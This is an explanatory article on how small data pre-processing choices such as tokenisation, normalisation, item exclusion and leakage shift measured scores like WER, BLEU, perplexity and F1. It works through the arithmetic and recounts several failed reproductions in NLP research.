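# How small data pre-processing choices change the measured accuracy of models

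## What happens to data before a model is scored

Researchers compare machine-learning models by scoring them on the same test data. Before scoring, programs cut the data into pieces, split text into words and rewrite it in a standard form. These routine changes, known as pre-processing, can lower a model's score even when its answer is correct. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) gives the example of a recording whose correct transcript is "It's twelve twenty-five" and a speech recogniser that writes "It's 12:25". The text-cleaning program that OpenAI released with its Whisper speech recogniser turns the transcript into "it is 1225" and the recogniser's output into "it is 12 25". The colon therefore produces a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, relative to the length of the correct transcript) of 66%, but readers can't tell the cause from that figure alone.

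Pre-processing, in the broad sense, covers every change to the data between the raw source and what the model or scoring program receives. Some writers define it more narrowly. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, exclude splitting text into tokens because they reserve the word for steps that alter a text's content, though they grant that others often include it. The broad sense is more useful for explaining why a score changed, since splitting a text into tokens differently can affect the score as easily as changing its wording.

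A pipeline is the ordered list of pre-processing steps, with their settings and software versions. The order of the steps can change the output. Whisper's program turns "One hundred, two, one, one." into the single number 10211, because it deletes the commas before it converts the number words. Kacprzak and Fraś wrote a similar program for Polish and had it convert the numbers first, which avoids this kind of ambiguity. Siino and colleagues note that a step that rewrites "not happy" as "sad" has to run before any step that deletes very common words, because otherwise the "not" may be gone.

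### Segmentation, tokenisation and normalisation

Segmentation cuts a continuous text, recording or image into the units that a program will process or score. English text is often split into sentences, which is difficult because full stops are ambiguous. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that a full stop can mark the end of a sentence, an abbreviation such as "Dr." or "Inc.", or both at once. Recordings are usually split into windows of time. A 60-second signal from a motion sensor yields 12 five-second windows if they don't overlap, and 23 if each overlaps the one before it by half.

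Tokenisation splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Standards differ even on what counts as a word. Jurafsky and Martin show a Chinese sentence meaning "Yao Ming reaches the finals" that has three words under one published standard, five under another, and seven if each character counts as a unit. English contractions raise a similar problem. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to treat "don't": leave it whole, break it at the apostrophe into three pieces, or split it into "do" and "n't". Lecture slides from Waterloo NLP add a fourth, "don" and "'t", which the tokeniser in the translation toolkit Moses produces.

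Most current language models use subwords instead, units that are often whole words but can be as small as a letter. Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build a set of them. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a training text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin run it on the ten characters ABDCABECAB. The most common pair is A followed by B, so AB becomes a token and the text shrinks to seven tokens. Next, C and AB merge into CAB, which leaves five. Real tokenisers learn tens of thousands of merges, then apply them in the same order to any new text.

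Subword tokenisers are sensitive to details that a human reader would ignore. In the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" is one token when it follows a space in lower case, but two tokens, "Any" and "how", when it opens a sentence with a capital. Lowercasing a test question therefore changes the tokens that the model receives, even though the question means the same. The number of tokens also depends on the language. A 16-word Spanish sentence from a recipe becomes 33 tokens, while its English translation becomes 18. Jurafsky and Martin call a standard tokenisation essential for replicating experiments, and note that perplexity, a common score for language models, assumes a fixed tokenisation.

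Normalisation rewrites data in a standard form. For text, this means choosing how to treat case, punctuation, numerals and spelling. The program in *Beyond Levenshtein* (2024), a work on finer-grained scoring of speech recognition, replaces "won't" with "will not", deletes "um", converts British spellings to American ones and brings "two thousand dollars" and "$2000" to a common form. It also stores the original form of every token it changes. Mielke and colleagues observe that tokenisers often rewrite text irreversibly while splitting it. A researcher who has only the tokens then can't recover the raw text to try a different rule.

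Normalisation changes the scale and spread of measurements. For heights of 160, 170 and 180 cm, one common method subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Another stretches the values to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0, 0.5 and 1. The first method has two versions, because statisticians compute the standard deviation by dividing either by the number of values or by one less than that. Dividing by one less gives −1, 0 and 1.

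### One sentence through two pipelines

The sentence "The well-known author doesn't own two thousand books" contains a hyphenated word, a contraction and a number, and people reasonably tokenise each of these in different ways.

One pipeline follows the Penn Treebank rules, a standard from collections of text that linguists have annotated for grammar. These rules keep hyphenated words together, split "n't" from contractions and make every punctuation mark a token. The other pipeline applies Whisper's English normaliser and then splits the text at spaces. As Kacprzak and Fraś describe it, the normaliser lowercases text, expands contractions, replaces hyphens with spaces, removes full stops and turns number words into digits.

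| In the sentence | Penn Treebank rules | Whisper's normaliser, then spaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | The | the |
| well-known | well-known | well / known |
| author | author | author |
| doesn't | does / n't | does / not |
| own | own | own |
| two thousand | two / thousand | 2000 |
| books | books | books |
| final full stop | . | (removed) |
| Number of tokens | 10 | 9 |

Only "author", "does", "own" and "books" appear in both columns. If a scorer put the correct transcript through the Penn Treebank rules and a perfect output through Whisper's, it would count seven errors against ten tokens.

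Either pipeline can be the right choice, depending on the task. A grammar analyser can use the full stop and needs the negation as a separate unit. A program that scores speech recognition can reasonably ignore capitals and hyphens, since nobody pronounces them. Problems arise when a table lists scores from different pipelines side by side.

### Training data, test data and two common scores

A model learns from training data. Its developers use separate development data to choose between versions and settings, and they hold back test data for the final score. They compare that score with the score of a baseline, an older or simpler method, on the same test data. Pre-processing affects all three portions of the data and can leak information between them. For example, the mean and standard deviation used to scale measurements should come from the training data alone, because including test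 items in the calculation brings information about them into training.

Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are spam, and a filter flags 25 messages, 15 of them correctly. The filter makes 15 mistakes (ten false alarms and five misses), so its accuracy is 98.5%, compared with 98% for a filter that never flags anything.

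F1 separates the two filters better. It combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are spam (15 of 25, or 0.60), with recall, the share of spam that the filter caught (15 of 20, or 0.75). F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The filter that never flags anything catches no spam, and its F1 is 0 by the usual convention.

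Accuracy and F1 also react differently to pre-processing. Suppose that removing duplicate messages before the test takes out 500 ordinary messages that the working filter had correctly let through. The filter's 15 mistakes are now among the remaining 500 messages, so accuracy drops from 98.5% to 97%. F1 does not change, because its formula does not count messages that the filter correctly let through.

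### Where a choice acts

Pre-processing can change a score by altering what the model learns from or receives, how its output is compared with the reference (the correct answer, transcript or translation), or which items count toward the score. Which of these it alters determines how much work an experimenter has to redo to measure the effect.

A team that removes common words from its training data has to retrain the model to measure the effect. If the team only reformats the test questions, it can keep the same model but has to run it on the questions again. Either change may alter the model's outputs.

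Choices about how to compare outputs with the reference answers don't change the outputs, so anyone who has saved the outputs can rescore them under a different rule. Whisper's colon and the rules for finding an answer inside a chatbot's reply are examples. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions, lowercases answers, drops articles and accepts a reply that contains the reference as whole words. This rule has the known weakness of accepting "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Hopper. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the study, also continues past the end of its answer and repeats itself. Cutting off the extra text before matching changes 9–19% of that model's labels on one task.

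Such rules can also be too strict. On Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of language models, the normalisation step for one test sometimes ignored correct numerical answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes a related fault in mathematics scoring. Models had to introduce their answer with a prescribed sentence, and some that worded it differently lost the point even when the answer was right.

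The choice of which items to count is easy to overlook because it seldom looks like a change to the data. A model sometimes refuses, crashes or rambles without reaching an answer. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small language models on mathematics, counts these cases as incorrect. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) excludes refusals from the analysis and fills the gap with up to three further attempts where available. Both policies are reasonable, but they give different numbers. If a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly and 18 wrongly, and gives no usable reply to the other ten, its accuracy is 72% when those ten count as incorrect and 80% when they are excluded. The same choice arises in speech recognition, where *AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech that mixes languages, counts an empty transcript as an error instead of skipping it.

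Researchers also remove items from the test set itself. While analysing the output of the speech recognisers, Kacprzak and Fraś found that two of the 130 recordings in a Polish test set did not match their transcripts, and removed them. This seems reasonable, and they reported it. Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues (2019) warn in *How we do things with words*, a guide to analysing text as social data, that even removing duplicates or documents in the wrong language can alter the data or how researchers interpret them. They ask researchers to report the choices they make in building or reusing a dataset.

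The same step can act at several of these points. A sentence splitter changes a translation model's input and may also change how many sentences are scored. Lowercasing might apply to the training data, the test input, or only the final comparison, and if a paper mentions only "lowercased text", the reader can't tell which.

### What makes a choice small

Here, a pre-processing choice is small if researchers would not present it as part of their method. Such a choice can still have a large effect. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), lowercasing and removing punctuation reduced the average word error rate from 21.83% to 11.29%. The same step can be small in one paper and the main subject of another. For example, tokenisation is the method in a paper that proposes a new tokeniser, but a detail of the set-up in a paper that uses an existing one to test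 something else.

The appendix of *SEPAL* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of several language models, describes a typical small choice. During development, its rule for extracting yes/no answers proved too narrow for replies with a label before the word, such as "A: Yes". *SEPAL* fixed the extractor, which all the methods shared, and rescored every affected output. Few readers would consider that rule part of the method, and many papers would not have mentioned it.

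Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to data preparation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these on mathematics tests. Changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random draws, gave accuracies with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. Differences in hardware can also change scores. One model's score on the same 30-question test varied by up to 8% across five computing clusters. Model settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, shifted accuracy by up to 15%.

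## Why a small change in the data can move a score

Most scores divide one count by another, such as errors by words or correct answers by questions. Pre-processing can change either count, so the score can move even if the model gets no better or worse. A few lines of arithmetic are usually enough to explain the change.

### Numbers and word error rate

The formula for word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

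S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the rent rose by one hundred and twenty five dollars in May", which has 12 words, and the recogniser's only mistake is to write "rows" for "rose". The word error rate (WER) is 1/12, or 8.3%. If a normaliser writes the number as 125 in both texts, the reference shrinks to 8 words and the same mistake raises the WER to 1/8, or 12.5%.

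Mistakes inside the number can move the score the other way. If a recogniser writes "one hundred and thirty nine" instead of "one hundred and twenty five", two of the 12 words are wrong (16.7%). In digits, writing 139 instead of 125 makes one of the eight words wrong (12.5%).

WER rises much more when the normaliser converts only one of the two texts. If the reference keeps its number words and a perfect output has "125", the scorer counts one substitution and four deletions, which gives a WER of 5/12, or 41.7%. If the reference has the digits and the output has the words, the scorer counts one substitution and four insertions, and WER is 5/8, or 62.5%.

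WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit. Kacprzak and Fraś give an example in which the reference is "Width is 0.01 mm." and the output is "Width is one hundredth millimeter." Whisper's normaliser deletes "mm" as a filler word, which leaves three words in the reference, and changes the output to "width is 100th of a millimeter". The output then has one substitution and three insertions against three reference words, so the WER is 133%.

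The change in N also depends on the language. After basic text cleaning, the number 1984 is one word in German, three in English, four in Polish, five in Spanish and six in French. Converting it to digits therefore does not change N in German but lowers it by five in French.

### A compound word and BLEU

BLEU scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

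Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference, with each sequence matching at most as many times as it occurs there. BP, a penalty for short output, equals 1 if the output has at least as many tokens as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the token counts of the reference and the output. Scoring programs pool the counts over the whole test set and usually multiply the score by 100.

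If the reference is "the editor saves rich-text files by default" and the output is "the program saves rich-text files by default", one word is wrong. The table shows the score when "rich-text" is one token and when it is split into "rich" and "text" in both texts.

| Length of sequence | Matches, "rich-text" whole | Matches, "rich-text" split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 6 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| 2 tokens | 4 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
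| 3 tokens | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 tokens | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| BLEU | 64.3 | 70.7 |

The wrong word makes the same number of sequences incorrect with or without the split, but splitting the compound adds one correct sequence at every length. The effect is larger in a single short sentence than across a real test set, where most sentences contain no such compound.

Splitting can also lower the share of matches. If the output had "editor" right but "word-processor" in place of "rich-text", the split would turn one wrong token into two, and the share of matching single tokens would fall from 6/7 to 6/8. If a researcher splits only the reference, no four-token sequence in the original example still matches, so BLEU for that sentence is zero.

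Post (2018) concludes in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that BLEU scores are comparable only when the reference translations are processed the same way. Many older translation systems had a limited vocabulary and replaced every rare word with a single marker for "unknown". If a researcher does the same to the reference, a "heron" mistranslated as a "stork" can count as a match, because both words become the marker. An early version of Post's own workflow accidentally processed the reference, which moved scores by half a point.

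### Perplexity and bits per byte

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. For a text with total loss L, N tokens and B bytes:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

The ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits.

Suppose two models each have a total loss of 700 nats on the same 1,000-byte text, so both give it a probability of e⁻⁷⁰⁰. The first model's tokeniser splits the text into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 700/250 = 2.8 and its perplexity is exp(2.8) = 16.4. The second model's tokeniser splits it into 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 3.5 and its perplexity is 33.1. The first model looks twice as good on perplexity only because its tokens are shorter. Both models have the same bits per byte, 700 / (1,000 × ln 2) = 1.01.

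It is quite ordinary for one tokeniser to split a text into 250 tokens and another to split it into 200. In *TREX*, Won, Yoo and colleagues (2026) trained tokenisers on different mixtures of 19 languages, and one produced 80% more tokens than another on the same Hungarian text.

*Byte Language Models* (2026) computes bits per byte as tokens per byte times loss per token, divided by ln 2. Written this way, the token count visibly cancels: 0.25 × 2.8 and 0.20 × 3.5 are both 0.7. The same reasoning gives a perplexity per word. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) converts between the two with

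perplexity per word = 2^(bits per byte × bytes / words)

If the 1,000-byte text has 180 words, both models have a perplexity of about 49 per word, though per-word perplexity depends on what counts as a word. The test program in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports bits per byte, perplexity per byte and perplexity per word.

Bits per byte lets us compare how compactly two models, each with its tokeniser, encode a text, provided both predict the same bytes. The comparison fails if one pipeline has discarded information. Mielke and colleagues point out that irreversibly normalised text may stand for many different originals, which inflates the probabilities a model assigns to it. Suppose the 1,000-byte text has 40 letters that are equally likely to be upper or lower case. Lowercasing them saves the model one bit per letter, so bits per byte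 falls from 1.01 to 0.97 even though the model is no better at predicting the language.

Bits per byte is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. An untrained model that assigns every token the same probability needs log₂ V bits per token, where V is the size of the vocabulary. With single bytes as tokens, V is 256 and the model needs 8 bits per byte. With 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each, it needs 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. Neither model has learned anything, but the larger vocabulary was built by counting frequent sequences in real text, which lowers the second model's score before training. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) measured this effect. Among untrained models, the vocabulary size with the lowest bits per byte was about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Two published tokenisers,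 both with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that if two tokenisers' untrained models make different predictions, no metric can meet all three of these conditions: only the true distribution of text gets the best score, equal predictions get equal scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte does not meet the third. That seems acceptable for comparing complete systems, but less so for comparing training methods.

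Fewer bits per byte does not guarantee better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 models that had the same layers and training documents but different tokenisers. The correlation between bits per byte and task scores ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on a mathematics test. It should be strongly negative if fewer bits per byte meant better performance. Noise in the task scores weakens any correlation, but the grammar test was the least noisy of the four tests and also the least correlated. This is partly because bits per byte counts every bit needed to encode the correct answer, including its format, while multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks highest.

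### Where a prompt ends

A tokeniser normally turns a string into one fixed sequence of tokens, but other sequences spell the same string. With the vocabulary a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, the string "cab" can be cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b. This example is from Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*. The model gives each sequence its own probability, and the probability of the string is their sum:

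P(string) = Σ P(token sequence), over all sequences that spell the string

If the four sequences have probabilities of 0.060, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, the string's probability is their sum, 0.066. Evaluators usually score only the tokeniser's default sequence and report 0.060.

*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues that evaluations should use the full sum because it better represents what the model can do. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum for two models, GPT-2 and BLOOM, from 30 sampled tokenisations of each text. The default sequence's log-probability was usually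 within 0.5% of the full one, though the gap reached 2% on transcribed speeches. Using only the default sequence therefore makes little difference when scoring whole texts.

A model can predict the wrong continuation when a prompt ends partway through a token. *SuperBPE* (2025) illustrates the problem with a tokeniser that has only the tokens A, B and AB. Suppose it also has a token C, and that 90% of the training texts read "AB" and 10% read "AC". The tokeniser encodes "AB" as a single token and "AC" as A followed by C, so the token B never follows A in the training data. If a user then types "A", the model receives the token A and predicts C with certainty, although B is the right guess nine times out of ten.

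Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, set out the correct calculation, which considers every token sequence whose text begins with the prompt. In this example, those are AB, with probability 0.9, and A + C, with probability 0.1, so the probability of B is again 0.9. They also show that without this calculation, adding a space to the end of the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the" lowers the probability that GPT-2 continues with "one" from 0.98 to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This happens because the model learned the space and the word as one token. A test question that ends with a space before the answer letter can cause the same problem.

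An English prompt that ends with a complete word and no space is usually safe, but this is less true of other kinds of text. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 14–25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia fall inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. They asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 93.9% of Chinese cases when the prompt stopped at a token boundary, but in only 15.4% when it stopped at a word boundary inside a token. Larger models did no better. Every test item had a word boundary inside a token, so the loss over ordinary prompts would be smaller. The model was evidently still able to complete the sentences, since accuracy on the same items rose to 100% with the method from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), which considers all the token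 sequences that fit the prompt.

### Items that drop out

If a model answers k of n items correctly and gives no usable answer to m of them, excluding those m items changes its accuracy from k/n to k/(n − m). This favours whichever model most often fails to give a usable answer, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while model B gets 66 right and 14 wrong and gives no usable answer to 20. A leads by 70% to 66% if unusable answers count as errors, but B leads by 82.5% to 70% if they are excluded.

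Removing the same items for every model is fairer, but it still moves the scores unless the removed items are exactly as hard as the rest. If d is the share of items removed,

accuracy on kept items − accuracy on all items = d × (accuracy on kept items − accuracy on removed items)

If a model scores 70% on the kept items and 40% on the removed tenth, removing that tenth raises its score by 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. Scores from the shorter test and the full test therefore aren't directly comparable, even if each is correct.

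Post reports that the English–German test set from the 2014 Conference on Machine Translation exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. The organisers removed about a tenth of the data because of problems, then corrected and restored it after the evaluation. Many researchers don't know there are two versions and don't say which one they used.

### Test data in the scaling step

Suppose a researcher scales measurements by their mean and standard deviation. The training values are 10, 20 and 30, and the one test value is 100. The training values have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so the test value becomes 9.8, far outside the range of the scaled training values. If the researcher uses all four values instead, the mean is 40, the standard deviation is 35.4, and the test value becomes 1.7. The training values also change, to −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28, so the model learns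 from numbers that depend on the test item, which can't happen with an item that arrives after training.

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, define the resulting bias as the expected error on the held-out data minus the expected error on new data:

bias = E[held-out error − error on new data]

Moscovich and Rosset show that a leak can bias the held-out error in either direction. A negative bias makes the model look better than it is, but when they rescaled five features before fitting a lasso (a linear regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero), the held-out error came out too high.

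Merging rare categories can have the opposite effect. Suppose a researcher merges every category that appears only once in the whole dataset, and the model can't predict anything about the merged group. A held-out item is part of that dataset, so its category stays separate if it also appears just once in the training data. A new item wasn't counted, so its category stays separate only if it appears at least twice in the existing data. The held-out item is therefore less likely to fall in the merged group than a new item. For 20 equally common categories, 20 training items, one held-out item and no noise, Moscovich and Rosset's formula gives a bias of −0.36 in squared error, on a scale where always guessing the average has an error of 1.

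The bias typically vanishes as the dataset grows, if the number of features stays fixed. But Moscovich and Rosset construct a transformation that leaves every item in the dataset unchanged and replaces any other item with a constant. The held-out score looks normal at any sample size, but the model is useless on new data. Nobody would use this transformation on purpose, but it shows that more data doesn't always remove the bias.

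Computing the transformation from the training data alone avoids the bias, but cross-validation uses each portion of the data in turn as the test set, so the researcher has to recompute the transformation for every split. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation for prediction, and seven of them had transformed the whole dataset before splitting it.

The effect of a leak depends heavily on what leaks. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 paired comparisons, with and without a leak, on eight datasets. It measures the change in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Scaling on all the data changed AUC by −0.01 percentage points on average. Copying a fifth of the test items into the training data added 1.5 points, choosing features using the test labels added 1.9, and replacing each category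 with its average label, test labels included, added 2.4. That last leak is worst when categories are small, because a test item's own label then makes up more of the average, about half in a category of two. It added 5.9 points with about two items per category and 0.6 points with fifty.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, reached a similar conclusion about scaling. Across 2,047 datasets, fitting the scaling or similar steps, such as feature encoding, on all the data raised AUC by less than 0.005. Both works used tabular data with random splits. The gap is much larger in an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), where accuracy was 88.3% with scaling on all the data and 82.5% with scaling inside each split, but that dataset is deliberately small and strongly shifted. For a large, uniform dataset, a leak through the scaling step probably matters very little.

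### The best of sixteen pipelines

Four yes-or-no choices, such as whether to lowercase, strip punctuation, expand contractions and remove duplicates, give 2⁴ = 16 pipelines. Suppose that all 16 are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance: each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and a standard deviation σ of 1 point. A researcher tries all of them on the test set and reports the highest score. Its expected value is

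E[highest score] = μ + σ × ∫ x × 16 φ(x) Φ(x)¹⁵ dx ≈ μ + 1.77σ

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The integrand covers the case where one of the 16 draws lands at x and the other 15 fall below it. The reported score is therefore about 1.8 points too high on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 0.56 points for two pipelines to 1.03 for four and 2.5 for a hundred. If the researcher runs the baseline with only one pipeline, the new method starts with a lead of 1.8 points that it has done nothing to earn.

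Real scores are seldom independent, since the pipelines usually share their test items and most of their training data. An unusually easy set of questions lifts all 16 scores together and gives the researcher nothing to choose between. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks to

1.77 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

If σ is 1 point, that is 0.88 points at a correlation of 0.75 and 0.35 points at 0.96. At a correlation of 1, the choice adds nothing, though all the scores may still be too high or too low together.

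If some pipelines really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. Choosing the pipeline on development data and scoring it once on the test data keeps that part and removes the part due to luck. Roth measured both parts for a related practice, choosing among model configurations or random seeds by their test scores. The best configuration gained 0.040 AUC on average, and the best of ten seeds gained 0.045. The gain from seeds had disappeared by 5,000 items, but some of the gain from configurations remained at 100,000, which Roth attributes to real differences between the algorithms.

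### What the arithmetic leaves open

Once the details are known, the formulas give the direction of an effect, but not its size on a real test set. The size depends partly on how often the data contain whatever the rule changes. In the transcripts that Kacprzak and Fraś used, words with digits made up 0.33% of an English set and 1.76% of a set of Polish parliamentary speeches, so a rule about numbers could affect about five times as large a share of the Polish set. It also depends on whether the competing models write numbers, compounds and answers in the same way, because a change that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect their ranking. The correlation between pipelines is just as hard to guess in advance, so someone has to run them to measure it.

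## Published results that could not be reproduced

Researchers sometimes discover the effect of a pre-processing choice by accident during a reproduction, which is an attempt to obtain a published result again from its description, data or code. They get a different score and look for the reason. Papers tend to describe the model at length but the data preparation only briefly, so anyone who rebuilds the system has to guess at the preparation.

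### A name recogniser that scored 20 points lower

In 2012 Nuno Freire and two co-authors published a system that finds the names of people, places and organisations in records about cultural heritage. They had little training data, so they added information from outside sources such as GeoNames, a database of place names. Marieke van Erp wanted to use the system but couldn't get the code, so she rebuilt it from the paper, with advice from Freire on the details. *Offspring from Reproduction Problems* (Fokkens, van Erp and colleagues, 2013) reports that the best run fell 20 points short of the published F1.

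| Names | Number in the data | Published F1 | Rebuilt F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 388 | 69 | 52.05 |
| Organisations | 157 | 70 | 41.74 |
| People | 614 | 69 | 49.73 |
| All | 1,159 | 69 | 49.45 |

Van Erp had to decide how to split the records into tokens, how thoroughly to clean up punctuation and other symbols, and how many decimals to keep in numerical features. The paper also didn't specify which versions of the outside sources to use or how to prepare them. Preparing one of these sources took 30 hours per run, so Van Erp couldn't try many variants.

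Fokkens and colleagues then removed every character except letters and digits, which cut the data from 12,510 tokens to 10,442 and lowered F1 by 15 points. For cross-validation, Van Erp had assigned whole records to the ten portions. Assigning individual sentences instead raised F1 from 49.45 to 58.02, probably because sentences from the same record, which can share names, then appeared in both the training and the test data. The standard deviation of scores across portions was as high as 25 points.

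None of this explains the missing 20 points. The change in tokenisation moved the score further from the published one, and Freire's team had not assigned single sentences to the portions. Fokkens and colleagues say they never identified the cause. The tokens may not have been the cause, since a standard name recogniser from Stanford came close to the published F1 after training on the tokens alone. The 15-point drop is still good evidence that a small dataset can be very sensitive to tokenisation.

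Lignos and Kamyab (2020) found an important obstacle when they tried to replicate a name recogniser. Two scoring programs treated malformed label sequences differently, and one gave F1 scores about 0.5 points higher.

### Word similarity in WordNet

The other case in *Offspring from Reproduction Problems* turned out better because Ted Pedersen, who had published the original results, could supply the intermediate ones. It involved WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links the groups in a hierarchy. Researchers have devised many ways to use WordNet to measure how similar two words are. To compare these measures, Pedersen used each one to rank 30 pairs of words by similarity, then correlated the ranking with one made by people.

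Fokkens and colleagues could not reproduce Pedersen's correlations between WordNet similarity scores and human scores, even with the same versions of WordNet and the similarity software. Pedersen then joined the project and sent his score for each word pair, and comparing the scores revealed three differences in method. The first attempt had treated all the words as nouns, while Pedersen had allowed every part of speech. The two sides had used different sets of human scores for the same 30 pairs, one from 1965 and the other from 1991. They had also handled ties differently when calculating the correlation. Of these differences, only the restriction to nouns is a pre-processing choice.

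Because of a bug, the restriction on part of speech at first seemed to make no difference. A second script that was supposed to allow every part of speech used only the first one it found, which was always the noun. Fokkens and colleagues saw the effect only when they compared their scores for individual pairs with Pedersen's, and they think they would probably never have replicated the result without those intermediate scores.

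They then varied each choice while holding the others fixed. Changing the parts of speech moved the correlation by at most 0.09 but changed a measure's rank in 208 of 504 comparisons. Changing the version of WordNet moved the correlation by up to 0.44 and changed the rank in 223 of 252. Those are the largest differences in correlation, and most were below 0.10. Across all the settings, one of the simplest measures, called "path", ranked anywhere from first to eighth. With so few word pairs, a single pair can change the ranking. For example, if a program allows verbs, "path" gives "chord" and "smile" a fairly high similarity, because WordNet's hierarchy of verbs is quite flat.

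### Frame semantic parsing

Frame semantic parsing means working out what kind of situation a sentence describes and who or what plays each part in it. *Debugging Frame Semantic Role Labeling* (Kabbach, 2017) gives the example "John bought a car from Mary for $5,000". The word "bought" evokes a buying frame, which is a schematic situation. John is the Buyer, the car is the Goods, Mary is the Seller and $5,000 is the Money. A parser has to find the words that evoke frames, choose the right frame for each, and find and label the roles. Researchers train and test parsers on FrameNet, a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated this way.

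A 2017 paper reported that a new system, OPEN-SESAME, scored an F1 of 64.6 on the last step of frame semantic parsing, finding and labelling the roles, against 63.1 for the best version of an older system, SEMAFOR. *Butterfly Effects in Frame Semantic Parsing* (Kabbach, Ribeyre and Herbelot, 2018) found that the two systems had received differently prepared data.

One difference was the dependency parser, a program that analyzes a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on. SEMAFOR applies rules to these links to list the phrases that could fill a role. If the parser makes a mistake, the list may omit the right phrase. SEMAFOR's published score relied on a parser from 2006, and OPEN-SESAME's on one from 2016.

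The test sets also differed. Both came from the same list of documents, but SEMAFOR's had 4,457 annotation sets, each labelling one frame-evoking word and its roles, and OPEN-SESAME's had 4,428. This was partly because OPEN-SESAME's data format can't represent overlapping roles. At least 162 of the 4,457 sets were duplicates, so the scorer counted some answers twice. At least one sentence was in both the training and the test data. Both systems also took their lists of frames and roles from the whole of FrameNet, including the test documents, which gave them some information about frames that never occur in the training data.

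Kabbach and colleagues removed the duplicates, compiled the lists from the training data alone and ran both systems on a common pipeline, which they released as the PYFN toolkit. SEMAFOR scored 60.4 and OPEN-SESAME 59.8 with the older grammar tools that SEMAFOR had used. The ranking changed again with a newer release of FrameNet, and once more with newer grammar tools. The table gives F1 for the best version of SEMAFOR and the version of OPEN-SESAME that uses a dependency parser.

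| Setting | SEMAFOR | OPEN-SESAME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| FrameNet 1.5, older grammar tools | 60.4 | 59.8 |
| FrameNet 1.7, older grammar tools | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| FrameNet 1.5, newer grammar tools | 63.1 | 61.2 |
| FrameNet 1.7, newer grammar tools | 63.3 | 61.8 |
| FrameNet 1.5, newer tools, predicted frames | 57.4 | 65.0 |
| FrameNet 1.7, newer tools, predicted frames | 56.9 | 64.3 |

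In the last two settings, the systems used frames that another program had predicted, while in the others they received the correct frames. The scorer for predicted frames also gives credit for the frames themselves, so scores from the last two settings can be compared with each other but not with the ones above.

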